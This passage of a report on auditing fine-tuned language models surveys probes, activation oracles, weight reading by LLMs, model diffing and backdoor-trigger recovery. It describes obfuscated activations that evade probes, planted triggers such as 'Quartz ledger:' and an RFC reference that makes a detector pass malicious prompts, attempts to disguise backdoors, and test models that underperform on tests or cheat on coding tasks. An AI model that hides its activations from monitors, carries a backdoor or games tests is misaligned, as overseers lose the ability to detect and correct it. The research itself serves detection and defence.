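Probes also do badly against someone trying to evade them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would produce harmful answers but harmless-looking activations. The share of harmful requests that a probe caught often fell from 100% to zero, while the attacks still worked 90% of the time. Khilar notes that hiding activations in this way made a model worse at writing database queries, but a developer who knew which probe an auditor planned to use might well accept that loss.

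### Asking a model about activations

A probe answers a single yes-or-no question, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Activation Oracles*. The auditor runs the suspect model on a text, copies some of its activations and inserts them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. Both the question and the oracle's answer are in English. The oracle starts as a copy of the suspect model, so it already represents things in much the same way.

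The researchers trained their oracles on several kinds of task. In one, the oracle answers questions about instructions in the other model's prompt. In another, it uses only the activations to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third, it predicts the words surrounding the point from which the activations came, which needs no human labels because the text contains the answers.

None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models, but the oracles could still identify facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to a model, when the input text mentioned neither. On four tasks of this general kind, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three of the four they matched or beat every method tested.

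This improves on a probe because the auditor can ask open questions. The bank's auditor could ask which companies the assistant favours without having heard of Larkfield. But the activations have to contain the answer, and an assistant dealing with a lost card may not represent Larkfield at all.

The oracle may also give a fluent answer based on its own prior knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) examined earlier methods of this type and found that a reader model could pass the usual tests without access to the other model's internals, because the input text was enough to answer the questions. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the reader model's knowledge rather than the other model's.

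An oracle that receives activations from a banking assistant could therefore produce sensible remarks about banking whatever the activations contain. To check, the auditor can ask the oracle the same question about the base model or another bank's assistant. If the answer stays the same, it probably isn't about the suspect model's fine-tuning. Like the name of a feature, an oracle's answer is a hypothesis that the auditor still has to test by running the model.

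### Readers trained on weight changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel et al., 2025) presents diff interpretation tuning, a method for training a model to describe what fine-tuning did to its weights. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of a base model, each with a known change, and paired each copy with a description of its change. They then trained a single adapter that, added to any copy, makes it describe its own change. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask that model what changed.

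The method gave accurate descriptions in two small-scale tests, one on hidden behaviours and the other on knowledge gained in fine-tuning. It requires the base model and many examples that the auditor makes, but none of the developer's data. For the bank's assistant, the examples might be hundreds of fine-tuned models, each trained to favour a different invented company.

The same approach has failed at finding triggers. According to Khilar, the trained reader recovered 0 of 100. A reader with a true success rate of 3% would still recover none about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so the test doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, but a 3% success rate would be no use to an auditor. The failure may be because the part of the network that recognises a trigger does nothing until the trigger appears, and so has little effect on the model's description of itself. Statistics computed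 directly on the weight difference have done better, at least on small models.

### Raw weights as text

According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, an MIT group led by the PhD student Rikiya Takehi published a blog post on 2 November 2026 about a much simpler approach. The group printed the weights of small neural networks as rows of numbers, gave the numbers to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked what each network had been trained to do. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, and called all of this weight-space programming.

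In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu contrasts the approach with 2026 work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and by Kabra and colleagues, who trained models specifically to read activations or weights. Astra and Claude are general-purpose models, used without such training.

The original post reported between one and four attempts at most questions, with no stated grading rules and no controls. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before starting it, asked most questions three to five times per network, and trained new networks for all the reading tests. The results on those tests were as follows:

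| Question about the network | Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | Claude (Kundu) |
|---|---|---|
| Which video game does it play? | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which components copy earlier text? | Exact in 3 of 3 networks | Measured one found in 15 of 15 attempts |
| What language did it train on? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
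| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The two studies used different networks, so the table doesn't show which model is the better reader.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks with random starting weights. Claude identified all ten as untrained, often by recognising the scale of the random numbers, so it wasn't naming a task for every network it saw. As a second control, Kundu reordered the hidden units of the trained networks without changing what they compute. This was less useful because Claude examines a network row by row and column by column, and reordering doesn't change the set of numbers in any input row or output column.

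### What Claude read and what it guessed

In the language experiment, Kundu asked Claude two kinds of question about the same weights. Kundu trained three small character-by-character language models, one each on Python code, English Wikipedia and Japanese written in Latin letters (romaji), then removed the tables that connect characters to activations. Without the tables, the models couldn't process text, and the remaining weights, about 7.1 million per model, gave no indication of which character was which. Claude could use Python to do arithmetic on the weights but couldn't run any layer.

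The first task was to find the copying heads, which are attention heads that look back to the last time the current character appeared and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They are part of how the model works, whatever it trained on. Kundu had already identified the correct heads by running the complete models on repeated random text, and found one above the chosen threshold in each model.

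Without any hint about method, Claude multiplied each head's matrices together to work out what the head attends to and what it passes on, then estimated which earlier heads feed into it. It named the measured copying head in all 15 attempts. On the Python and English models it also named a few heads whose measured scores were below the threshold, but every head it named scored higher than any it left out.

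The second task was to name the training language. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers are not evidence that it could tell the languages apart. It scored 0 out of 5 on Python and 0 out of 5 on romaji. Claude had some of the evidence it needed. It estimated that the model used about 75–100 distinct characters for Python and 26–38 for English and romaji, but it explained away the high figure for Python. It never considered romanised Japanese.

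Claude showed similar defaults in the other experiments. One image network drew circles, but in all seven attempts Claude answered that it drew handwritten digits, probably because digits are a standard dataset for small greyscale image models. Kundu's marking rule counted one of the five main attempts as correct only because the answer mentioned a ring, so the score of 9 out of 15 is slightly too high.

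In another experiment, Kundu took networks trained on four simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, and padded them with unused inputs and outputs so that their shape wouldn't reveal the problem. The padded shape accidentally matched that of a popular moon-landing game, and Claude named that game as the problem in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then chose a new shape, but it matched a different benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. In this second version, all seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs were right, and the other 21 were wrong. So the weights contained enough information to identify the problem, but Claude usually relied on the shape.

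The Atari result combines reading the weights with recall. Each network received the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input and chose a joystick action. Claude correctly picked out the bytes with unusually large weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then matched them to published lists of what each byte stores, which it remembered from its own training. It named Pong and Freeway in 5 of 5 attempts each and Breakout in 4 of 5, but never named Ms. Pac-Man, for which it recalled no list that fitted. A reader would have no published list to match against for a network trained on unpublished data, such as a bank's customer conversations.

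Across the experiments, Claude read parts of the mechanism from the weights, but its answers about training data largely followed its prior expectations. This is a problem for an auditor who wants a substitute for the data, because such expectations are right about ordinary training data but wrong about the unusual data an audit is meant to find. "English", for example, scored 5 out of 5 on the English model. Testing on typical models would therefore overstate a reader's accuracy. Claude's stated confidence was only sometimes a useful guide to whether its answers were reliable. It was 0.3–0.4 for the language guesses, but about 0.82 for the wrong answers about the moon-landing game.

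Astra's score of 6 out of 6 on the language question suggests that the limit differs between readers. But the test had only two attempts on each of three networks and no controls, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

### Picking out the sycophant

Sycophancy is closer to what auditors care about, and here Claude did better than Astra. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. In the training questions, a user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat the user's suggestion. Claude received both models' weights, including the vocabulary tables that Kundu had withheld in the language experiment.

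Claude calculated how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3" from its input to its output. In one model of each pair, heads in the later layers copied labels much more strongly, and Claude identified that model as the sycophantic one. It was right in all six attempts, two for each pair.

Claude's two attempts on each pair always named the same head, so its six correct answers count as only three correct choices between two models. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The vocabulary tables made the calculation possible, and Takehi doesn't say whether Astra had them. The heads Claude named also failed Kundu's check of where the difference lay, though that check measured what heads attend to, and Claude's claim was about what they copy. When Kundu let Claude see attention patterns on prompts it chose itself, Claude was again right six times out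 of six, and all the heads it named passed the check.

Claude also knew from the question that one of the models was sycophantic, so it only had to work out which one. Someone training a probe likewise starts with a suspected problem to look for. Kundu's experiment doesn't show what Claude would have found if asked what, if anything, was wrong with either model.

### Reading an unfamiliar network

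In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested the original claims on the original networks. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they must have been using the weights.

Weaker readers were less reliable. On the shuffled game networks, where there was nothing left to read, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" 7 times out of 8, with a median confidence of 80%. An auditor who ran it only on a real Pac-Man network might have wrongly concluded that it could read the network.

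The team then designed and trained networks for three new games. Astra could tell where things were on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights. It mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what, and often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit. Researchers had already described the copying heads in Kundu's experiment in detail, and neither model has shown that it can work out a new mechanism from trained weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the model it tested without tools, describing that model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

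Both models did succeed in reading one kind of network. Goworek and colleagues gave them a Breakout network that Astra had written by hand, without training, and asked for an equivalent Python program. Each model's program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But Astra had written the network as a set of on-off rules, using only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Training sets nearly all of a network's weights, mostly to small values, and spreads the computation across them. An auditor is therefore unlikely to receive a production model that is organized as clearly as Astra's network.

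### Small networks and poisoned ones

All of these networks are small. The Atari policies have 13,586 weights. The Gemma models, the largest in Kundu's reading tests, have about 100 million weights that differ within a pair. Kundu's compact text format uses about 2.6 tokens per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 21 billion tokens, far more than any current model can take in. A reader would have to analyse such a model with code, as Claude did with the larger networks.

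*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 reading, repair and writing tasks on networks with up to 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks without running them but could not yet repair language models. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the MIT work, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably has the ability only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, models that read networks may improve as interpretability researchers publish more, but they will be least useful on whatever those researchers have not yet studied.

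In a test that resembles a real audit, Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text, with no means of running code, and asked it to pick out the poisoned one. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the model was poisoned during its original training and in 7 of 10 when it was poisoned in later training. It also picked out a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Astra did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these runs. An auditor with that result would have good reason to demand the training data but would not know what to search it for.

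## Comparing a model with the base model it was trained from

An auditor who also has the base model only needs to work out what fine-tuning changed. The change is usually small. In experiments by Khilar, an ordinary fine-tune altered the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. Both versions contain what the base model had learned about boats, insurance and English grammar, so subtracting one set of weights from the other removes most of it.

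The auditor can run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, or subtract their weights without running the suspect model.

### Subtracting activations

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by a slightly different amount on every text. Averaging over many texts cancels the part of the shift that varies and keeps the part that fine-tuning adds everywhere. If activations had only two numbers, two texts might give these results:

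| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (3, 1) | (3.2, 1.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Football report | (−2, 4) | (−2.2, 4.5) | (−0.2, 0.5) |

The average difference is (0, 0.5), so fine-tuning has pushed the activations in the second direction whatever the text is about.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this constant shift often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data, even when the texts have nothing to do with it. Their method has four steps:

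1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the samples. This gives one difference for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each difference into words. One way is to apply the model's own final step, which converts activations into scores for the next token. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which word the model produces next.
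4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

One of their test models had been trained on risky financial advice. The words from step 3 included "stocks", "options" and "investments". In step 4, the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

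The method was tested on 33 models, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a word. The last was a model with a preference for cats, from the subliminal learning experiments.

To measure how much the differences reveal, the researchers gave the results of steps 3 and 4 to GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both versions of the model. GPT-5 then described the likely purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers gave other GPT-5 agents only ordinary replies but let them send more prompts.

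| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

An agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the subject, such as cake baking for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. Higher grades required specific claims from the documents, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The differences were therefore a good guide to the topic of the fine-tuning data but a much poorer one to its content.

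An auditor can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about its training data. The agent examining the model that preferred cats received the highest grade because it identified that preference. But it also concluded that the developer had fine-tuned the model on content about cats and pets, when the data contained only numbers.

In these tests, the researchers compared the test model with the chat model they had made it from. An outside auditor may have only the pretrained version, from before any chat training, so the difference will also include the effects of chat training. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using the pretrained version for five sets of false facts in two models, and the agents' grades did not differ significantly.

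### Narrow data and mixed data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always treating cake-related words as slightly more likely. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the base model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third model's result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

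More varied training data weakened the trace, as expected if overfitting is the cause. The researchers added ordinary web text to a training set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 ordinary documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, adding 4,000 removed the trace almost completely, although that model also absorbed the false facts less well. The researchers found little or no trace in models that had been through broad chat training.

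They warn that narrowly trained test models are therefore easier to read than the models developers actually release. An audit method that has succeeded only on such test models may work less well on released ones. A developer might also be able to hide a topic easily by adding ordinary text to the training set, since such text is free and adding it looks like good practice.

The bank's conversations are narrow in that they are all about banking, so the average difference between the model and its base would probably give words such as "account" and "mortgage". But the Larkfield habit appears only when a customer mentions a boat, so averaging over unrelated text would remove most of what the auditor wants to see.

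### Differences that appear only on some inputs

A crosscoder can pick up changes that averaging would miss. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared list of features and, for each feature, a direction in each model's activations. If the direction for feature i has length a in model A and length b in model B, then a / (a + b) measures model A's share of the feature. A value near 1 means that only model A uses it, and a value near 0.5 means that both do. Training favours shared features because they help to reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, corrected for this by making some features exclusive to each model. On artificial data with known differences, their version found more of the real differences but also more false ones. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations.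 An auditor would face the problems described earlier for sparse autoencoders, including the risk that the crosscoder has no feature for a rare behaviour.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with ordinary changes by reproducing them before making the comparison. The auditor starts with a clean model, such as the base model, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

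Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where x is a prompt, l is a layer, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the reference model and the suspect at the end of the prompt. The reference model picks up the suspect's general style and knowledge this way. It has no opportunity to learn a hidden behaviour if none of the prompts set that behaviour off.

The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and scores each one by how much the activations still disagree:

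score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so a layer contributes nothing when that angle is zero. A high score means the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that the reference model didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering a broad range of everyday requests. None contained the trigger, but the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored nearly three above. An auditor who looked at the highest-scoring groups could have made a good guess at the trigger.

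The researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect. They measured the rankings with a standard score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top, and compared it with the average for a random order:

| Suspect | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Gemma 2 model that underperforms on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
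| Qwen2.5, for censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, for censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The last two are the only suspect models with no planted behaviour, and they gave the weakest results. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups was in the top ten, so an auditor who read only those ten would have learned nothing about censorship. The OLMo model's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant. The model's later training was also almost entirely on graded tasks, so the ranking may have detected that training in general rather than the cheating.

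The method also depends on the collection containing prompts that resemble the trigger. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few that were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but not for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", which has no similar prompts in an ordinary collection. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find an arbitrary trigger from ordinary prompts.

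The choice of prompts for matching would also matter in the bank's case. If the auditor used 10,000 of the bank's own customer messages, about 100 would mention boats. The reference model might then learn the Larkfield habit too, and the difference would shrink. Prompts from another source would be safer, as long as few of them mentioned boats.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model during training whenever its activations moved away from the clean model's. This damaged the backdoor, which fired on fewer than half of its triggers even with the mildest penalty. At that penalty, the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. They tested only one backdoor and one kind of evasion, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

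### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor who runs a suspect model has to choose its inputs. Khilar's method avoids that choice by looking for the trigger in the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's. The test models are the capital-city models described earlier, with triggers such as "Quartz ledger:".

The idea is that a model has to recognise its trigger before it can respond to it. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the matrices that process that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects this token more than others. For a matrix M, let ΔM be the suspect's version minus the version in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. If x(k) is the activation that token k typically produces at that layer, then ΔM x(k) is the change in what the matrix computes for that token. The salience of token k is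 the average size of this change over the relevant matrices at one layer:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔM x(k)‖ over the matrices M

Khilar measures x(k) on the base model by placing each token after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". The auditor therefore doesn't have to run the suspect model, which is useful if they worry about what it might do.

Ranking tokens by salience alone doesn't work. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that their salience scores had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. The score therefore mostly reflects the base model, which makes some tokens look important in every fine-tune.

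The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, computes salience for the difference between each pair of them, and records the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for every token. The suspect's score then becomes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

With invented numbers, three tokens might come out as follows:

| Token | Salience in suspect | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
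|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| " capital" | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| " ledger" | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 |

By salience, " ledger" comes last. By z it comes first, because clean fine-tunes hardly ever affect it this much.

The method computes z at several early layers, separately for the attention matrices and the MLP's input matrices. It keeps each token's highest value, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reports the top token. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":", the method ranked " ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data had also included decoys such as "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered honestly, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

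Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which are small models with quite different designs. It also succeeded on all six in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the capital cities poorly. In a comparison on three earlier triggers, the method found all three with standardisation and none without it. The clean fine-tunes did not have to be about capital cities.

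This result is striking for question 3 because trying every possible phrase would take so long. The auditor still has only one of the four tokens, but Khilar expects that trying the obvious completions would be enough to confirm the backdoor.

Some backdoors would make this easier, because they fire on much less than the full trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small model to detect malicious prompts. Its backdoor made it pass them as harmless if they began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a type of internet standard. At full strength, the backdoor worked 96% of the time with references to any RFC, but only 17% of the time with similar references to other standards. An auditor who recovered "RFC" would have had a working trigger. With a second, longer trigger, the model learned a combination of several words, so a single token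 might not have been enough.

### What the trace means

A backdoor can work without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the method had scanned, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, an attempt to disguise a backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A high score is therefore evidence that training once attached something to a token, but the auditor has to run the model to find out whether the behaviour is still there.

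An auditor might also use the highest z to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar's original version raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both fine-tuned with smaller training steps than the models used for comparison. Rescaling the differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the rescaled version missed no backdoors. This is encouraging because an auditor rarely knows how a developer trained a model. But six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would flag none of six about half the time (0.9 to the power of 6 is 0.53).

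Attackers who knew how the method worked were able to defeat it.

The conditions were also favourable in other ways. One training example in eight contained the trigger, compared with one in a hundred in the bank's data, and none of the models had more than about half a billion weights. Khilar used only fixed phrases, whereas the bank's assistant responds to a topic, which customers can raise with "boat", "yacht", "mooring" or many other words. Fine-tuning might have changed the weights a little for all of these words without making any one stand out.

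### Weight classifiers and model size

Most earlier methods that use only weights test whether a model is poisoned but don't try to identify the trigger. The auditor trains or collects many clean and poisoned models, computes statistics on each model's weights, and uses them to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The auditor can then use it to check a new model in moments, without running the model.

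The largest test of this approach came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives results for one team's weight classifiers. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.95 on language models that answer questions, 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures, and 0.99 on one set of malware detectors but 0.72 on a later set.

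*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler classifier that takes a model's weights as input, with or without first subtracting those of a reference model. Across six rounds of the programme, subtraction raised the AUROC in three, for instance from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models, and made no difference in two. In the remaining round, on object detection, the classifier was close to chance with or without subtraction, although another team's method reached 0.93.

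Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". They suggest that a large model has more room for a backdoor to be spread over many small changes, each too slight to stand out. They also caution that part of the decline may come from having too few training examples, because the larger models in their comparison by size produced more statistics per model, and a classifier needs more examples to cope with those. As models grew, methods that search for a trigger by running the model did better than weight analysis. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights.

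Lelle found a similar decline between a smaller and a larger model in the same family. The tests used LoRA adapters, which contain only the change to the base model, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. Lelle measured how much the size of the change varied between parts of the network. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. In the version with 7 billion weights, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70. The random starting point of the training run affected the weights more than the poison did.

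The same statistic scored only 0.56 on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The average size of the change separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six, and Lelle identified that statistic by using knowledge of which adapters were poisoned. Even on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, a threshold set for one size of adapter missed every poisoned adapter of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger size.

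An auditor therefore needs a new classifier for each base model, and often for each way of fine-tuning it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Khilar cites a detector whose developers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The poisoned examples have to resemble the attack the auditor is looking for, but the auditor doesn't know what that attack is. Even after a positive result, the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour, as was the case when Astra chose the poisoned model in the earlier experiment.

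### When there is no clean model to compare with

These methods all need a trustworthy model to compare the suspect model with. Minder and colleagues' method needs an earlier version of the same model, and Khilar's needs the base model and several clean fine-tunes. An auditor who has the base model can make clean fine-tunes by training it on ordinary data, but nobody can recreate the base model without repeating the pretraining. A regulator who demands a model's weights should therefore ask for the base model's weights at the same time.

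If the developer releases only the finished model, another company's model is a poor substitute for the missing base model. Weights from different architectures can't be subtracted because the matrices have different shapes. Even models with the same architecture don't line up if they started from different random weights, since units that do the same job may be in different positions. TrojAI's linear classifier had this problem with small image networks trained from scratch. Its AUROC was 0.54 on networks that read handwritten digits, and rose to 0.87 when the researchers sorted the weights within each matrix before comparing them. Sorting removes the effect of the order but also discards information about position.

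Activations are easier to compare across unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two models from different companies. The features that only Qwen used included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those that only Llama used included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive subjects. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

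These are real differences, and the researchers found them without deciding in advance what to look for. But two companies' models differ in thousands of ways, and such a comparison doesn't show which differences were planted and which are ordinary consequences of training on different text. The bank's auditor would have to find Larkfield among all of them. Haselhorst and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. For some suspect models, the clean model they used was a relative of the suspect rather than its ancestor. Two models with separate chat training handle sensitive requests differently even if neither has been tampered with, and they had no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

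A behaviour that arose in pretraining is harder still to detect, because the base model has it too. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the base model with 250 poisoned documents, as in the pretraining experiments described earlier, and it survived the bank's fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model would remove most of the evidence. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's method come from the same base, so they would carry the same backdoor, and its trigger would look normal in all of them. An auditor who found nothing unusual in the difference could correctly conclude that the bank had added nothing, but miss the backdoor the assistant inherited.

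To catch that backdoor by subtraction, the auditor would need a version of the base model saved before it was trained on the poisoned documents. Developers often save versions during pretraining but seldom release them. If the documents were scattered throughout the corpus, as they were in those experiments, even the early versions would have been trained on some of them.

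## Recovering the training text and its mixture from the weights

An auditor can compare a model with its base to learn what subject the fine-tuning covered or which token to be suspicious of, but the comparison doesn't provide any training text to read. Some researchers have tried to learn more about the training data by estimating how much of each kind of text a developer used, searching for public documents that would have changed the weights in the same way, and prompting models until they repeated memorised passages.

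### Estimating the mixture

WARP, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a fine-tuning set. The auditor needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a few thousand labelled examples from the source the developer drew on. For the bank's assistant, these would be customer conversations sorted into categories such as mortgages, cards and lost passwords.

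Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. If the bank trained mostly on mortgage conversations, the overall change from the base model to the assistant should point more in the direction that mortgage conversations push than in the direction that card conversations push. WARP measures this in four steps:

1. Create 15 models between the base model and the fine-tuned one by mixing their weights: θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ_base + αₜθ_ft, with αₜ rising in even steps between 0 and 1. These replace the versions saved during training.
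2. At each of these models, compute an alignment score for every labelled example i.
3. Rescale the scores at each model to run from 0 to 1, and average them within each category.
4. Convert the averages into shares that add up to 1.

The alignment score in step 2 is

mᵢ,ₜ = (−gᵢ(θₜ) · vₜ) / ‖vₜ‖, where vₜ = θ_ft − θₜ

Here gᵢ(θₜ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, so training on that example would push the weights in the direction −gᵢ(θₜ). The vector vₜ points from the intermediate model to the finished one, and dividing it by its length ‖vₜ‖ leaves only its direction.

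Suppose a model has two weights, which fine-tuning moved from (0, 0) to (3, 4). At the halfway point, v is (1.5, 2) and its length is 2.5. A mortgage conversation that pushes the weights by (1, 2) scores (1.5 + 4) / 2.5 = 2.2. A card conversation that pushes them by (2, −1) scores (3 − 2) / 2.5 = 0.4. The mortgage conversation fits the change better, which suggests that the bank used more conversations like it.

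WARP has two ways of doing step 4. The simple version averages each category's score over the 15 models to get mₖ, then makes the category's share proportional to exp(mₖ/τ), where τ is a number chosen in advance. For two categories with average scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and τ = 0.5, the shares are 73% and 27%. In the learned version, the auditor fine-tunes the base model many times on known mixtures and trains a small network to predict the mixture from the scores.

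Huang and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models. They took four labelled collections of text, such as news articles sorted by topic, and treated each label as a kind of data. For each collection they fine-tuned 40 copies of each model on 5,000 examples, mixed in different proportions. The error is the average gap between a category's estimated share and its true share:

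| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares for every category | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by category | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, learned version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

On GPT-2, even the learned version was wrong by about 10 percentage points per category, a third less than the error from assuming equal shares. Its advantage was smallest on the collection with ten categories, where its error was 6.3 points at best, compared with 6.9 for equal shares.

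The simple version is less reliable than Huang and colleagues suggest. They write that it beats all the baselines, but on BERT it did worse than membership inference. When they repeated the news test on GPT-2 models trained for longer, its errors were 0.183 and 0.193, slightly worse than the 0.179 from assuming equal shares. The learned version's errors were 0.147 and 0.124, but it learned from models that the researchers had produced in the same way as the test models. An auditor might not be able to do this, because they often won't know how the developer trained the suspect model.

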